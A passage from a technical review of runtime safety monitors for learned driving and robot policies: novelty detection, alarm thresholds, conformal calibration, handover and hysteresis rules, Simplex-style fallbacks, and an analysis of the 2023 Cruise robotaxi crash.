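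This explanation probably carries over to driving better than the ranking does. Two policies that have learned by trial and error to pass a parked car on different sides would disagree even on a familiar street. Networks that predict whether a given manoeuvre ends in a collision have one correct answer to agree on, like the value functions. Steering networks trained on the same recordings fall somewhere in between, since they all learn from the same human choices.

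Novelty detection's success in streaming carries over less well to driving. The detector scored the mean and variability of recent network speeds, a few numbers that capture most of what matters for streaming. A camera image has thousands of values, most of them irrelevant to steering. A mistake in streaming also causes only a pause or a blurred picture, so the system can wait for several suspicious readings before it switches to the fallback.

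### Richter and Roy's doubts about ensembles and dropout

Richter and Roy wrote in 2017 that ensemble, bootstrap and dropout methods "may not efficiently provide accurate uncertainty estimates" for inputs very different from the training data. Several later results support this. Osband and colleagues found cases where bootstrap networks can all give the same prediction without any data, and where the spread of dropout's predictions does not depend on the amount of data. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on letters after training them on digits, and most made high-confidence predictions. In extreme weather, more than half the alarms from Grewal and colleagues' small ensemble were wrong.

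Several tests support using an ensemble's uncertainty estimates as an alarm. In Grewal and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of five ran faster than the autoencoder and predicted failures better overall, so the doubt about ensembles' efficiency did not hold for a small steering network. In Filos and colleagues' tests, the ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign of crashes on roads that were not in the training data. In McAllister and colleagues' model-car test, the bootstrap predictor averted far more crashes than the VAE's novelty score. These results do not show that the estimates are correct probabilities, but they need not be for an alarm to be useful.

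The doubt about dropout alone looks largely justified. In Grewal and colleagues' tests, its advantage over the autoencoder could have been due to chance, and it raised many more false alarms than a small ensemble. Lütjens and colleagues got useful results by combining dropout with bootstrap, but those results don't show what dropout contributed.

The driving networks in these tests are small compared with current end-to-end models, so the results may not transfer to them. Sharing one pretrained network and varying only the last layers would take less computation than using five copies of a large model, but Ovadia and colleagues' results are evidence against that design. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, dropout in the last layer alone had a median calibration error of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for dropout throughout the network. Measuring the spread of many paths from a single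 network also takes less computation, but in Wintel and colleagues' 2025 planner the spread mostly reflected what other road users might do.

An ensemble and an autoencoder make partly different mistakes, so a vehicle could run both and respond to either alarm, but this would cause more false alarms. Together they would still miss some dangers, probably including the grey crate, whose plain surface is easy to reconstruct.

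## Setting the threshold and timing the handover

An autoencoder and an ensemble both output a number, and the vehicle needs a rule for deciding from that number when to switch. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on familiar images, such as the 95th percentile that Amini and colleagues used. This fixes the share of familiar frames that exceed the threshold and requires no examples of unfamiliar input, but it does not control how many unfamiliar images are missed, which depends on how high those images score.

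### Training scores and held-out scores

A threshold set at a percentile of the training errors is often too low. An autoencoder that overfits has partly memorised its training images, so it reconstructs them better than new images of the same kind of road. Suppose 95% of the training errors are below 0.010, but only 80% of the errors on new images of familiar roads are. A threshold of 0.010 would then flag 20% of new familiar frames instead of the intended 5%. Engineers can avoid this by taking the percentile from images held out of training.

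The held-out images should come from separate drives, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a random split would put near-copies of training images in the held-out set. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a network that locates the runway while an aircraft lands, and they split their images by runway for the same reason.

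One of their monitors used its training images to set a normal range for each of four image properties, such as brightness, with cut-offs at extreme values such as the outer 1%. Cutting 1% from each end of the four ranges should exclude at most about 8% of the training images. The monitor rejected 19% of test images of 79 other runways. Some of those images really were unusual, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the difference, but the training figure would have been a poor forecast of the number of alarms.

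*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) fits a gamma distribution to the training errors and sets the threshold from it. The average squared error roughly follows this distribution, which has a long upper tail, if the error at each pixel follows a bell curve. For one VAE, the fitted 95th percentile is 46% above the average error and the 99th is 70% above it. The table shows how a VAE with thresholds set this way performed on a simulated car with three steering networks. The rates are calculated over stretches of about three seconds.

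| Target false-alarm rate | False alarms in familiar conditions | False alarms in changed conditions | Failures detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |

Although the thresholds were set from reconstruction errors on the training data, they met their false-alarm targets in familiar conditions. But those test laps used the same three tracks as the training laps, so overfitting would hardly have mattered. When the light or weather changed without causing a failure, the false-alarm rate was more than twice the target.

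### Thresholds fitted to failures

Engineers who have recordings of failures can choose the threshold that minimizes the total harm from missed failures and false alarms. Suppose threshold A misses 10 of 100 recorded failures and raises 2,000 false alarms, while threshold B misses 20 and raises 500. If a missed failure is *C* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 10*C* + 2,000 for A and 20*C* + 500 for B. A is better only if *C* is above 150. If failures are ten times rarer on the road than in the recordings, A is better only if *C* is above 1,500, so a threshold that suits the test set may be wrong for the vehicle.

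*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) argues against using any failure data, because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings and the range of possible failures is too large to cover. For a driving policy, a threshold fitted to skids in the rain may be useless for a blocked lane.

### False alarms and delay

A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Even if all of them are familiar, a 95th-percentile threshold flags 5%, or 5,400 an hour, so a vehicle can't switch to the fallback at every flagged frame.

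One remedy is to switch only after five flagged frames in a row. Frames are not independent, but if they were, the chance of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, which would give about one alarm every 30 hours. In practice, a row of trees that the autoencoder rebuilds badly may stay in view for ten seconds and produce 300 flagged frames. If all 5,400 flagged frames came in stretches like this, there would be 18 alarms an hour, and the five-frame rule would remove none of them. Each alarm needs at least five flagged frames, so the true rate for a given car could be as high as 1,080 an hour, and engineers can only find it by counting alarms over many hours of ordinary driving.

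Waiting for five frames delays the handover by only 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres a second travels 3.3 metres. During a one-second wait, it would travel 20 metres.

### Adding up evidence over time

A moving average is less fragile than a test that requires a run of flagged frames, where a single frame just under the threshold resets the count. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* averages the last few reconstruction errors so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. Suppose familiar errors are around 0.02, the threshold is 0.04 and the average covers ten frames. A single frame with an error of 0.10 raises the average only to 0.028. If the error rises to 0.06 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the sixth frame.

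A cumulative sum (CUSUM) can also detect a small rise that lasts. With *s* for the new score, the running total is

*S_t* = max(0, *S_{t−1}* + *s_t* − *δ*)

The allowance *δ* is set slightly above the normal score, so the total stays at zero on familiar roads. With *δ* = 0.03 and an alarm when the total exceeds 0.1, a lasting error of 0.06 adds 0.03 per frame and triggers the alarm at the fourth frame. A lasting error of 0.035 adds only 0.005 per frame but still triggers it at the 21st, whereas the moving average would never reach its threshold. The drawback of this sensitivity is that a long leafy street with an error of 0.035 would also trigger the alarm.

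### Conformal prediction and martingales

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined a cumulative sum with conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into a statement about false alarms. Their detector works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside calibration images that the VAE did not train on (2,040 in the main test) and store their reconstruction errors.
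2. For each new camera frame, the VAE draws several codes, for example ten, and rebuilds the image from each.
3. Each of the ten errors receives a p-value, the share of calibration errors that are at least as large. An error that only 1% of the calibration images reach has a p-value of 0.01.
4. The program combines the ten p-values into one number, *M*.
5. It adds the logarithm of *M* to a cumulative sum and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold *τ*.

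The formula for step 4 is

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ *ε* · *pₖ*^(*ε*−1) d*ε*

For *ε* = 0.5, each p-value contributes a factor of 0.5/√*p*, which is 0.71 for a p-value of 0.5 and 5 for a p-value of 0.01. The product of ten such factors is 0.03 if every p-value is 0.5 and almost ten million if every p-value is 0.01. The integral averages over all values of *ε* between 0 and 1, so the designer does not have to choose one.

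If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar data, *M* is a martingale, so its expected value stays at 1 however many p-values it includes. The chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000.

The basic guarantee concerns a single p-value. If the detector flags every image with a p-value below 0.05, it will flag at most about 5% of familiar images, whichever score it uses. This requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely. Video violates this requirement because, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains, each observation in a time series depends on earlier ones, and conditions can drift.

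Cai and Koutsoukos therefore take the ten p-values from one frame instead of ten successive frames. This only partly solves the problem, because all ten rebuilt versions come from the same image. If the VAE rebuilds something in that image badly, all ten errors are large, and *M* counts the same evidence ten times. In one of their familiar test runs, an ordinary speed-limit sign lowered the p-values and raised the alarm total this way. The guarantee does not cover the final alarm either. They chose *δ* and *τ* by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, which requires test runs where the start of the unfamiliar input is known.

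The main test simulated a car with an emergency braking system approaching a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain grew heavier than any in the training data. With ten reconstructions per frame, the best setting detected all 92 and raised no alarm in the other 108. The average delay was 18.65 frames, or 0.93 seconds at 20 frames a second. A car still travelling at 95 km/h covers about 25 metres in that time. Part of the delay is harmless, because the rain increased gradually and had only just passed the training limit when measurement of the delay began.

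The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. An example run lasted seven seconds, and 108 runs of that length would total less than 13 minutes of driving.

A second version of the detector uses a network that maps familiar images close to a single point and scores each image by its distance from that point. It combines p-values from successive frames, which are clearly not independent as the method assumes, but it still reacted faster. With a window of 20 frames, it detected the rain after 13.3 frames without false alarms. It took 2.2 milliseconds per frame, while the VAE took 37 milliseconds with ten rebuilt versions and 75 with twenty. The frames are 50 milliseconds apart, so the VAE with twenty versions takes longer than the time between frames.

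*CODiT* (2022) instead includes the order of the frames in the score. It measures how far a short sequence departs from the usual patterns over time, so it can detect a drifting car. It combines several such tests with a guarantee on false detections.

### Calibrating on whole drives

Keeping only one number per drive also avoids the problem of dependence between frames. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) smooths the scores of a two-armed robot and records the highest value in each normal run. The threshold is a percentile of these maxima. Frames within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The false-alarm rate is also easier to interpret. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90th percentile, which accepts a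 false alarm in about one successful run in ten.

The number of calibration drives limits how low the false-alarm target can be. Suppose engineers have 20 calibration drives and want false alarms in at most 5% of new ones. If they set the threshold at the second-largest of the 20 maxima, a new drive has a 2/21, or 9.5%, chance of exceeding it. They have to use the largest, which lowers the chance to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction for sample size and treats its false-alarm level as approximate. A target of 1% needs at least 99 drives.

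These methods were developed for robot arms that repeat short tasks. A longer drive has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set using ten-minute drives would be too low for hour-long trips. Ward and colleagues also warn that the guarantee no longer strictly holds once wear, sensor drift or changing surroundings make later runs differ from the calibration runs. Some robot monitors, such as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), vary the threshold with the time since the task began, because scores usually follow a similar course in each run. This is harder to apply to driving, where events don't happen at the same times on every trip.

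Römer and colleagues reduce false alarms with a monitor that responds only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also unusually uncertain. This combination cannot raise more false alarms than either test alone. In five simulated and real robot settings, it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods they compared it with. But a policy that drives confidently into an unfamiliar obstacle does not trigger the uncertainty test, so for a car this rule gives up some of the protection that a novelty detector is meant to add.

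### Returning control to the policy

With a single threshold, control switches back and forth when the novelty score wavers around it. If the threshold is 0.05 and the scores are 0.049, 0.051, 0.048 and 0.052, control changes at every frame. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for returning control to the learned policy than for handing it to the fallback. With a return threshold of 0.03, the same scores cause one handover and no return.

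*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a robot that smooths and folds cloth and can hand control to a person. A network predicts how much the robot's action would differ from the person's, and the robot hands over control when the predicted difference is large. Once the person is in control, the robot compares its proposed action with the person's and resumes only when the two are close.

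| Rule | Successes | Switches in ten trials | Human actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No handover | 0 of 10 | none | none |
| One threshold | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| Two thresholds | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

With one threshold, the robot often took back control before the person had finished the difficult part. The better rule added hysteresis but also replaced a predicted difference with a measured one, so hysteresis alone does not account for the improvement. A car could compare the policy's command with the fallback's in the same way, but the commands of a deliberately cautious fallback will often differ from those of a policy that is driving well.

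Rapid switching between two controllers can be dangerous even if each is safe on its own. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a car that alternates between them every few hundredths of a second drives roughly straight into the obstacle, as it would if the two commands were blended.

Control theory covers a more general version of the problem. A controller may let an error, such as the distance from the lane centre, grow briefly before it shrinks. Suppose that *t* steps after a switch, the error is at most *κ* · *ρᵗ* times its starting value, with *κ* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.9. After one step, this limit is 1.8 times the starting error, so a system that switches at every step could let the error grow indefinitely. After seven steps, the limit is 0.96 times the starting error, so the error has shrunk. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) therefore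 requires each controller to stay in charge for a minimum period, called the dwell time, which must exceed log *κ* / log(1/*ρ*) steps, or 6.6 in this example.

A learned driving policy comes with no such *κ* and *ρ*, so the calculation can't prove that a car is stable under both controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the dwell time only to give the fallback long enough to steady a delivery robot before the learned controller resumes. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) has a similar rule that the risk must have been acceptable for *T* seconds.

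A fixed wait can be longer than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the robot returns control from the fallback as soon as it is close enough to its path and points along it. The threshold for returning control is a fraction *α* of the boundary of a region where the fallback is proved stable. In simulations that matched the mathematical model, with a conventional controller in place of the learned one, the robot stayed within its one-metre limit even though a fault reversed that controller's steering for three seconds.

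In a more realistic simulator, the robot strayed by 2.4 to 3.3 metres when the handover rule predicted its position one control step ahead, and by about 1.7 metres when it predicted two steps ahead. Changing *α* between 0.8 and 1 made no consistent difference. Handing over earlier therefore helped much more than making the return stricter.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) returns control from the fallback only if a new alarm is unlikely within the next *m* steps. One condition is that the safety margin is at least *m* times its current change per step. A two-metre margin that changes by 0.1 metres per step meets this condition for *m* up to 20. The paper treats the return rule as a matter of convenience because the switch to the fallback still protects the system afterwards.

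That reasoning works if the switch depends on proven physical limits, but a novelty detector can miss the danger the second time. Suppose the fallback stops a car in front of a plain wall, which the autoencoder reconstructs easily. The novelty score falls, so the policy resumes control and drives into the wall. Before returning control to the policy, the vehicle therefore has to check that the space ahead is free as well as that the novelty score is low.

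### Planning within familiar predictions

A planner can also use novelty to choose its actions, without a threshold or a handover. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* does this for a simulated robot arm. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the state after each action. A VAE then rebuilds every predicted state, and the planner favours the sequences with the lowest cost:

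cost = distance to the goal + *w* · (sum of the reconstruction errors)

The robot thus avoids actions whose results the world model has little basis for predicting. The remaining distance to the goal fell by 7% when the arm pushed small particles, 27% with a rope and 42% with a cloth. These are averages over only five scenes per task, using the best of several values of *w* for each task. With *w* = 0.125, the result for the particles was worse than without the novelty term. According to the paper, the method is also biased against unseen states, even when one would be the better choice.

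This approach could help a car steer away from some kinds of novelty, such as an unusually tight gap between parked vehicles, but not from snowfall or a broken camera, which affect every possible path. If all the predicted states are unfamiliar, the planner still picks the least unfamiliar one, so the car would also need a threshold for stopping. The method also depends on the world model predicting an unfamiliar state when an action would lead to one, but the model that Seo and colleagues tested sometimes predicted a safe, familiar state instead.

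### Operating range, novelty and model error

A novelty threshold is the wrong tool for some dangers. Dario and colleagues divide runtime monitors into three kinds by what they check:

- An operating-range monitor checks whether the system is being used under the conditions its designers specified. For the runway detector, it compares the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits, using sensors other than the camera.
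- A novelty monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. It doesn't use the network's internal features or outputs.
- A model-error monitor looks for signs of a mistake in the network's internal features or outputs. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout belong here.

In Hodge and colleagues' traffic sign examples, the Chinese sign is outside the operating range, the rare European sign is novel, and the sign the network failed to learn causes a model error.

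The runway network was wrong on 20% of the ordinary test images. The table shows how many of these errors each monitor caught and how many images it rejected in total.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating range | 23% | 21% |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% |
| Model error | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the share of errors it caught would equal the share of images it rejected. On ordinary images, the first two monitors did hardly better than this, and only the model-error monitor was clearly useful. The network had correctly handled most of the images that the three monitors rejected together. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss of correctly handled images is too high for safety-critical use.

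Damaging the images changed the ranking. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The novelty monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, while the model-error monitor caught only 6%. The novelty monitor in this test measured only simple properties such as brightness, so an autoencoder might do better on ordinary images.

The three kinds of monitor also give different amounts of warning. A model-error monitor can warn only after the network has processed the image, and a novelty monitor only after the camera has recorded something unfamiliar. An operating-range monitor can often use a map or a weather forecast to warn minutes before the car leaves its range. Waymo's interim response to the flooding recall worked this way, so it didn't need an alarm when a car reached the water.

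## What the vehicle does after the handover

After an alarm, the fallback takes over at whatever speed and position the learned policy has reached. It can prevent a crash only if a safe manoeuvre still exists from there. Richter and colleagues use the term inevitable collision state for a situation in which no sequence of actions, however long, avoids a collision. A car is in such a state when it enters a hairpin bend too fast to make the turn.

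Conventional planners check what the vehicle could do after each manoeuvre. They usually leave room for an emergency stop within the observed free space, as Richter and Roy's cautious fallback does. An aircraft that can't hover needs a holding pattern instead, a loop it can repeat indefinitely.

### Keeping only manoeuvres that can end in a stop

A car at speed *v* that starts braking after a delay *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a* needs this much room:

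distance = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33 metres while braking, so it stops in about 43 metres. It needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², it needs 77 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

A planner can apply this to every motion primitive in its library. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s and every primitive lasts half a second. The sensors have detected 50 metres of free road straight ahead and 70 metres along a path that curves slightly left.

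| Primitive | Distance covered | Stopping distance afterwards | Total | Free road | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight on at 20 m/s | 10 m | 43 m | 53 m | 50 m | rejected |
| Straight on, braking to 17 m/s | 9 m | 33 m | 42 m | 50 m | kept |
| Slightly left at 20 m/s | 10 m | 43 m | 53 m | 70 m | kept |

The planner then picks whichever of the two remaining primitives better meets its objective, such as saving time. If the sensors find more free road during that half-second, the next round of planning may again allow driving straight ahead at 20 m/s.

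Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Quadrotor Navigation in Diverse Environments using an Onboard Depth Camera*, built this rule into a drone for search and rescue. The drone plans 12 times a second:

1. The planner generates a library of arcs with different rates of turn and climb, all at the same forward speed.
2. It looks up points along each arc in the depth images of the last second, and discards any arc that comes too close to an obstacle.
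3. It picks the remaining arc that ends nearest the goal.
4. It schedules the first part of that arc, followed by a stop in known free space.
5. If the next round finds a usable arc, the new plan replaces the stop. Otherwise, the drone carries out the stop.

The drone stops by default, without needing an alarm. In 450 simulated flights through caves, mines, sewers and factories, it collided once. It reached its goal in 82% of the flights, and nearly all the others ran out of time. An earlier planner in the same comparison often crashed because its abrupt emergency stops made the drone lose stability.

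A check against free space treats the world as stationary. *Reactive Integrated Mission and Motion planning* (2017) uses a condition that also covers moving obstacles. A robot at speed *v* that brakes at rate *B* must keep its distance from the nearest obstacle above

*v*² / (2*B*) + *V* · *v* / *B* + *D*

where *V* is the obstacle's speed and *D* a safety margin. Braking takes *v*/*B* seconds, so the middle term is the distance the obstacle can cover in that time. For a car braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s adds 5 metres. An oncoming car at 20 m/s adds 67 metres, which brings the total to 100 metres before any delay or margin. The condition ensures that the robot has stopped before a collision, but something can still hit it while it stands there.

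### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies the same principle to any controller that engineers cannot verify. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe an early version, which lets factories replace control software while the machines are running. A simple, trusted controller is ready to take over from the new software. In one demonstration, audience members put bugs into the control software of a computer that was balancing an upright pendulum, and the balancing did not degrade.

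Lui Sha gave the idea its best-known form in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. If engineers cannot verify a fast sorting program, a small checker can test whether its output is in order. If it is not, a slow, verified program can redo the work. A steering command often cannot be checked for correctness this way, but the system can safely execute it if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state.

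Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Yang, Islam and colleagues call the states from which the simple controller guarantees recovery the recoverable region. If *R* is this region, the switch allows a command *u* in state *x* only if

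*f(x, u, w)* lies in *R* for every possible disturbance *w*

Here *f* gives the next state, and *w* represents disturbances such as a gust of wind. If the vehicle starts inside *R* and the switch applies this rule at every step, the simple controller can always take over in time.

For a car whose simple controller brakes in a straight line, *R* contains every combination of speed and free distance that leaves room to stop. At 20 m/s, the car needs 43.3 metres. Suppose the switch runs ten times a second and the car has 45 metres of free road. The car could still stop, but one more step at 20 m/s would leave only 43 metres, so the switch has to act at 45 metres.

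Switching also takes time. For a version with three computers that monitor one another, Sha and colleagues prove that the computers replace a faulty controller within twice the longest sampling period. If that period is 50 milliseconds, a car at 20 m/s travels up to two metres before the replacement. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting the vehicle's course. Without a deadline, a backup that is certain to steer a car back into its lane may do so too late to avoid a lorry.

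### A novelty alarm as the switch

The Simplex rule depends on the vehicle's state, such as its speed and distance from obstacles, but a novelty detector scores the camera image. The score may be low when a car travelling at 20 m/s on an ordinary road is 30 metres from a stopped lorry and can no longer stop in time, and high when the car approaches a strange roadside mural with 200 metres of free road ahead.

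Even a perfect novelty detector would not solve this, because the image may become unfamiliar only after the car has left the recoverable region. This could happen to Richter and Roy's robot at a blind corner, and any delay in detection makes it more likely.

A vehicle can use both tests. It checks at every step whether it still has room to stop, whatever the novelty score, and hands over control if that check fails or the novelty detector raises an alarm. The vehicle will then always have room to stop when a novelty alarm occurs, provided the stopping check is correct. The detector is still useful because a path can pass the stopping check and still be wrong. For example, a car on the wrong side of an empty road or in a lane closed for construction may have plenty of room to stop.

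### Planning a way out in advance

The stopping check depends on knowing where the vehicle is and what lies ahead. If a neural network supplies that information, an unfamiliar image can make both the policy and the check fail. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone designed a planner for this case in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). They criticise earlier systems, including Richter and Roy's, for relying on fallbacks that suit only one application or that the designers assume to be safe.

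Their method uses model predictive control and needs a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely without the failed perception system. For a drone, this could be standing in a field after landing. Each round of planning has five steps:

1. The network estimates the vehicle's state from the camera image.
2. The planner computes a normal plan towards the goal and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set. The fallback plan may use only measurements that stay reliable, such as speed from wheel sensors.
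3. It accepts the fallback plan only if the plan is safe for every expected disturbance and every estimation error up to a chosen limit.
4. It makes both plans begin with the same action, and the vehicle carries out that action.
5. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the vehicle follows the rest of the stored fallback plan. If not, the planner starts again.

When the alarm comes, the vehicle has always just completed the first action of a full fallback plan, so the remaining actions still fit its position. The planner also computed those actions before the perception failed.

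Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a road without landing on it. The drone slowed down before the road until its planner had found a fallback that would carry it across even without vision. Another version that computed a fallback only after its vision had failed crash-landed on the road.

The vehicle provably stays within its safety limits if an acceptable pair of plans exists at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first estimation error above the chosen limit. Raising this error limit makes the vehicle more cautious all the time, because every plan must allow for larger errors, but lowering it triggers the fallback more often.

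To satisfy the second condition, they calibrate the alarm on recorded runs with conformal prediction. From each run in which perception failed, they take only the novelty score at the moment when the error first exceeded the limit. With *n* such failures, the chance of missing a new one is at most

*δ* + 1 / (*n* + 1)

where the engineers choose *δ*. A useful alarm with a total miss rate of 5% needs at least 20 recorded failures, and one with 1% needs at least 100. This bound holds only if the vehicle meets the same mix of conditions as in the calibration runs. Otherwise the formula gains a third term for the difference, which engineers cannot bound tightly without further assumptions. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a new kind of failure.

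The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading, and an autoencoder trained on images from the same weather supplied the novelty score. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs with different weather and times of day and tested it on 900 more.

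The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms when the bound was 5%. With the required safety set at 90%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over would have ended in failure without it.

These are strong results for an autoencoder alarm, but the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of simulated weather. A 90% requirement also allows one run in ten to fail, which would be far too many for a car. Standing still on the runway counts as permanently safe because the rules only require the aircraft to stay within six metres of the centre line. Once the fallback takes over, the method does not let the aircraft return to normal operation.

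### Sensors, shared failures and other road users

A proof that the vehicle can stop depends on sensors measuring the free space accurately. The quadrotor that Lee and colleagues built collided four times in 26 real flights. Three happened in a forest because the depth camera did not detect thin branches, so the planner treated the space as free.

The fourth happened in a cave during a stopping manoeuvre. The planner had selected the right fallback, but dust stirred up by the rotors disrupted the downward-facing camera that the fallback depended on. The drone's position estimate drifted, and the drone followed its stopping path into the ground.

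A fallback can fail in this way whenever it shares its perception with the system it replaces. The small drone in *MonoNav* (2023) stops and lands if no motion primitive keeps a set distance from every obstacle on its map. It builds this map by estimating depth from a single camera's images. If an unfamiliar surface makes the estimates wrong, the map can show free space where there is a wall, and the drone will not stop for it.

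Lidar or radar can provide a separate measurement, as long as the fallback uses it directly. One of the driving models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested hit the printed wall even though it had lidar input. A simple rule comparing the lidar distance with the stopping distance would probably have triggered the brakes.

A vehicle can also stop when its position is too uncertain. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, used a Simplex design on a test track where model cars had been colliding. The new vision system output a confidence level for each car's location, and the cars stopped when their locations were too uncertain. In trials, the vision system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. Stopping is a good response on a test track because the other cars belong to the same system. On a public road, a stopped car relies on the drivers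 behind it to notice and brake.

### The 2023 Cruise crash

A fallback aims to bring the vehicle to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre that leads there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The engineering body SAE, in its recommended practice J3016, defines the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, since the risk does not have to be the lowest possible. Safety is also explicitly outside the scope of J3016.

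A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how much this matters. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman's reconstruction from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, it started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

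Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the vehicle moved. After a collision, its software either pulled the vehicle over or kept it where it was, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software misclassified this crash as a side impact and commanded the vehicle to pull over. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and describes a software update that would have kept the robotaxi stationary.

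The emergency braking had begun late but worked to some extent. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, but it still detected something in the road and braked for it. The pull-over manoeuvre needed much more information, including whether anyone was under the vehicle. The robotaxi's body had partly hidden the pedestrian from its lidar. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. The vehicle might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if it had not registered abnormal wheel slip and cut the manoeuvre short.

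Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including any who may be underneath it. It should also wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi was already pulling over. A short wait might have prevented it from dragging the pedestrian.

Staying put can also cause harm. Koopman describes earlier tension between Cruise and the city over robotaxis that blocked traffic and interfered with emergency crews, and suggests that criticism of stranded vehicles may have encouraged Cruise to design its vehicles to pull over so quickly. At the crash scene, emergency workers asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the vehicle still while they freed the pedestrian. A robotaxi in front of a fire engine may need to move, but one with a person underneath must not, so a fallback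 that follows fixed rules still needs reliable information about the scene.

### Safety layers in 2025 and 2026

Companies now add checks around large end-to-end models. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to vehicle makers, promotes end-to-end driving in its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* and recommends combining generative AI with guardrails and good uncertainty estimates. Its Halos safety system, announced in March 2025, includes what it calls an "algorithmic safety layer" alongside its hardware and driving software.

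NVIDIA is exploring models that predict how unusual situations will develop, to work out which anomalies call for fail-safe behaviour and which the car can ignore. McAllister and colleagues' black ceiling is an example of the same problem. The company presents this work as research rather than a finished product.

Waymo's separate onboard layer tests each proposed path rather than how familiar the image is, so it is closer to the Simplex rule than to novelty detection. Such checks can miss hazards, since Waymo's vehicles still drove into floodwater and closed lanes in 2026.

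A collision-free path can still take the vehicle somewhere it should not go. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) test a monitor for such cases in a highway simulator. They give the car faulty commands that make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its fuel budget. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would break a driving-safety limit or make the mission impossible. The fallback then follows the lane and slows down.

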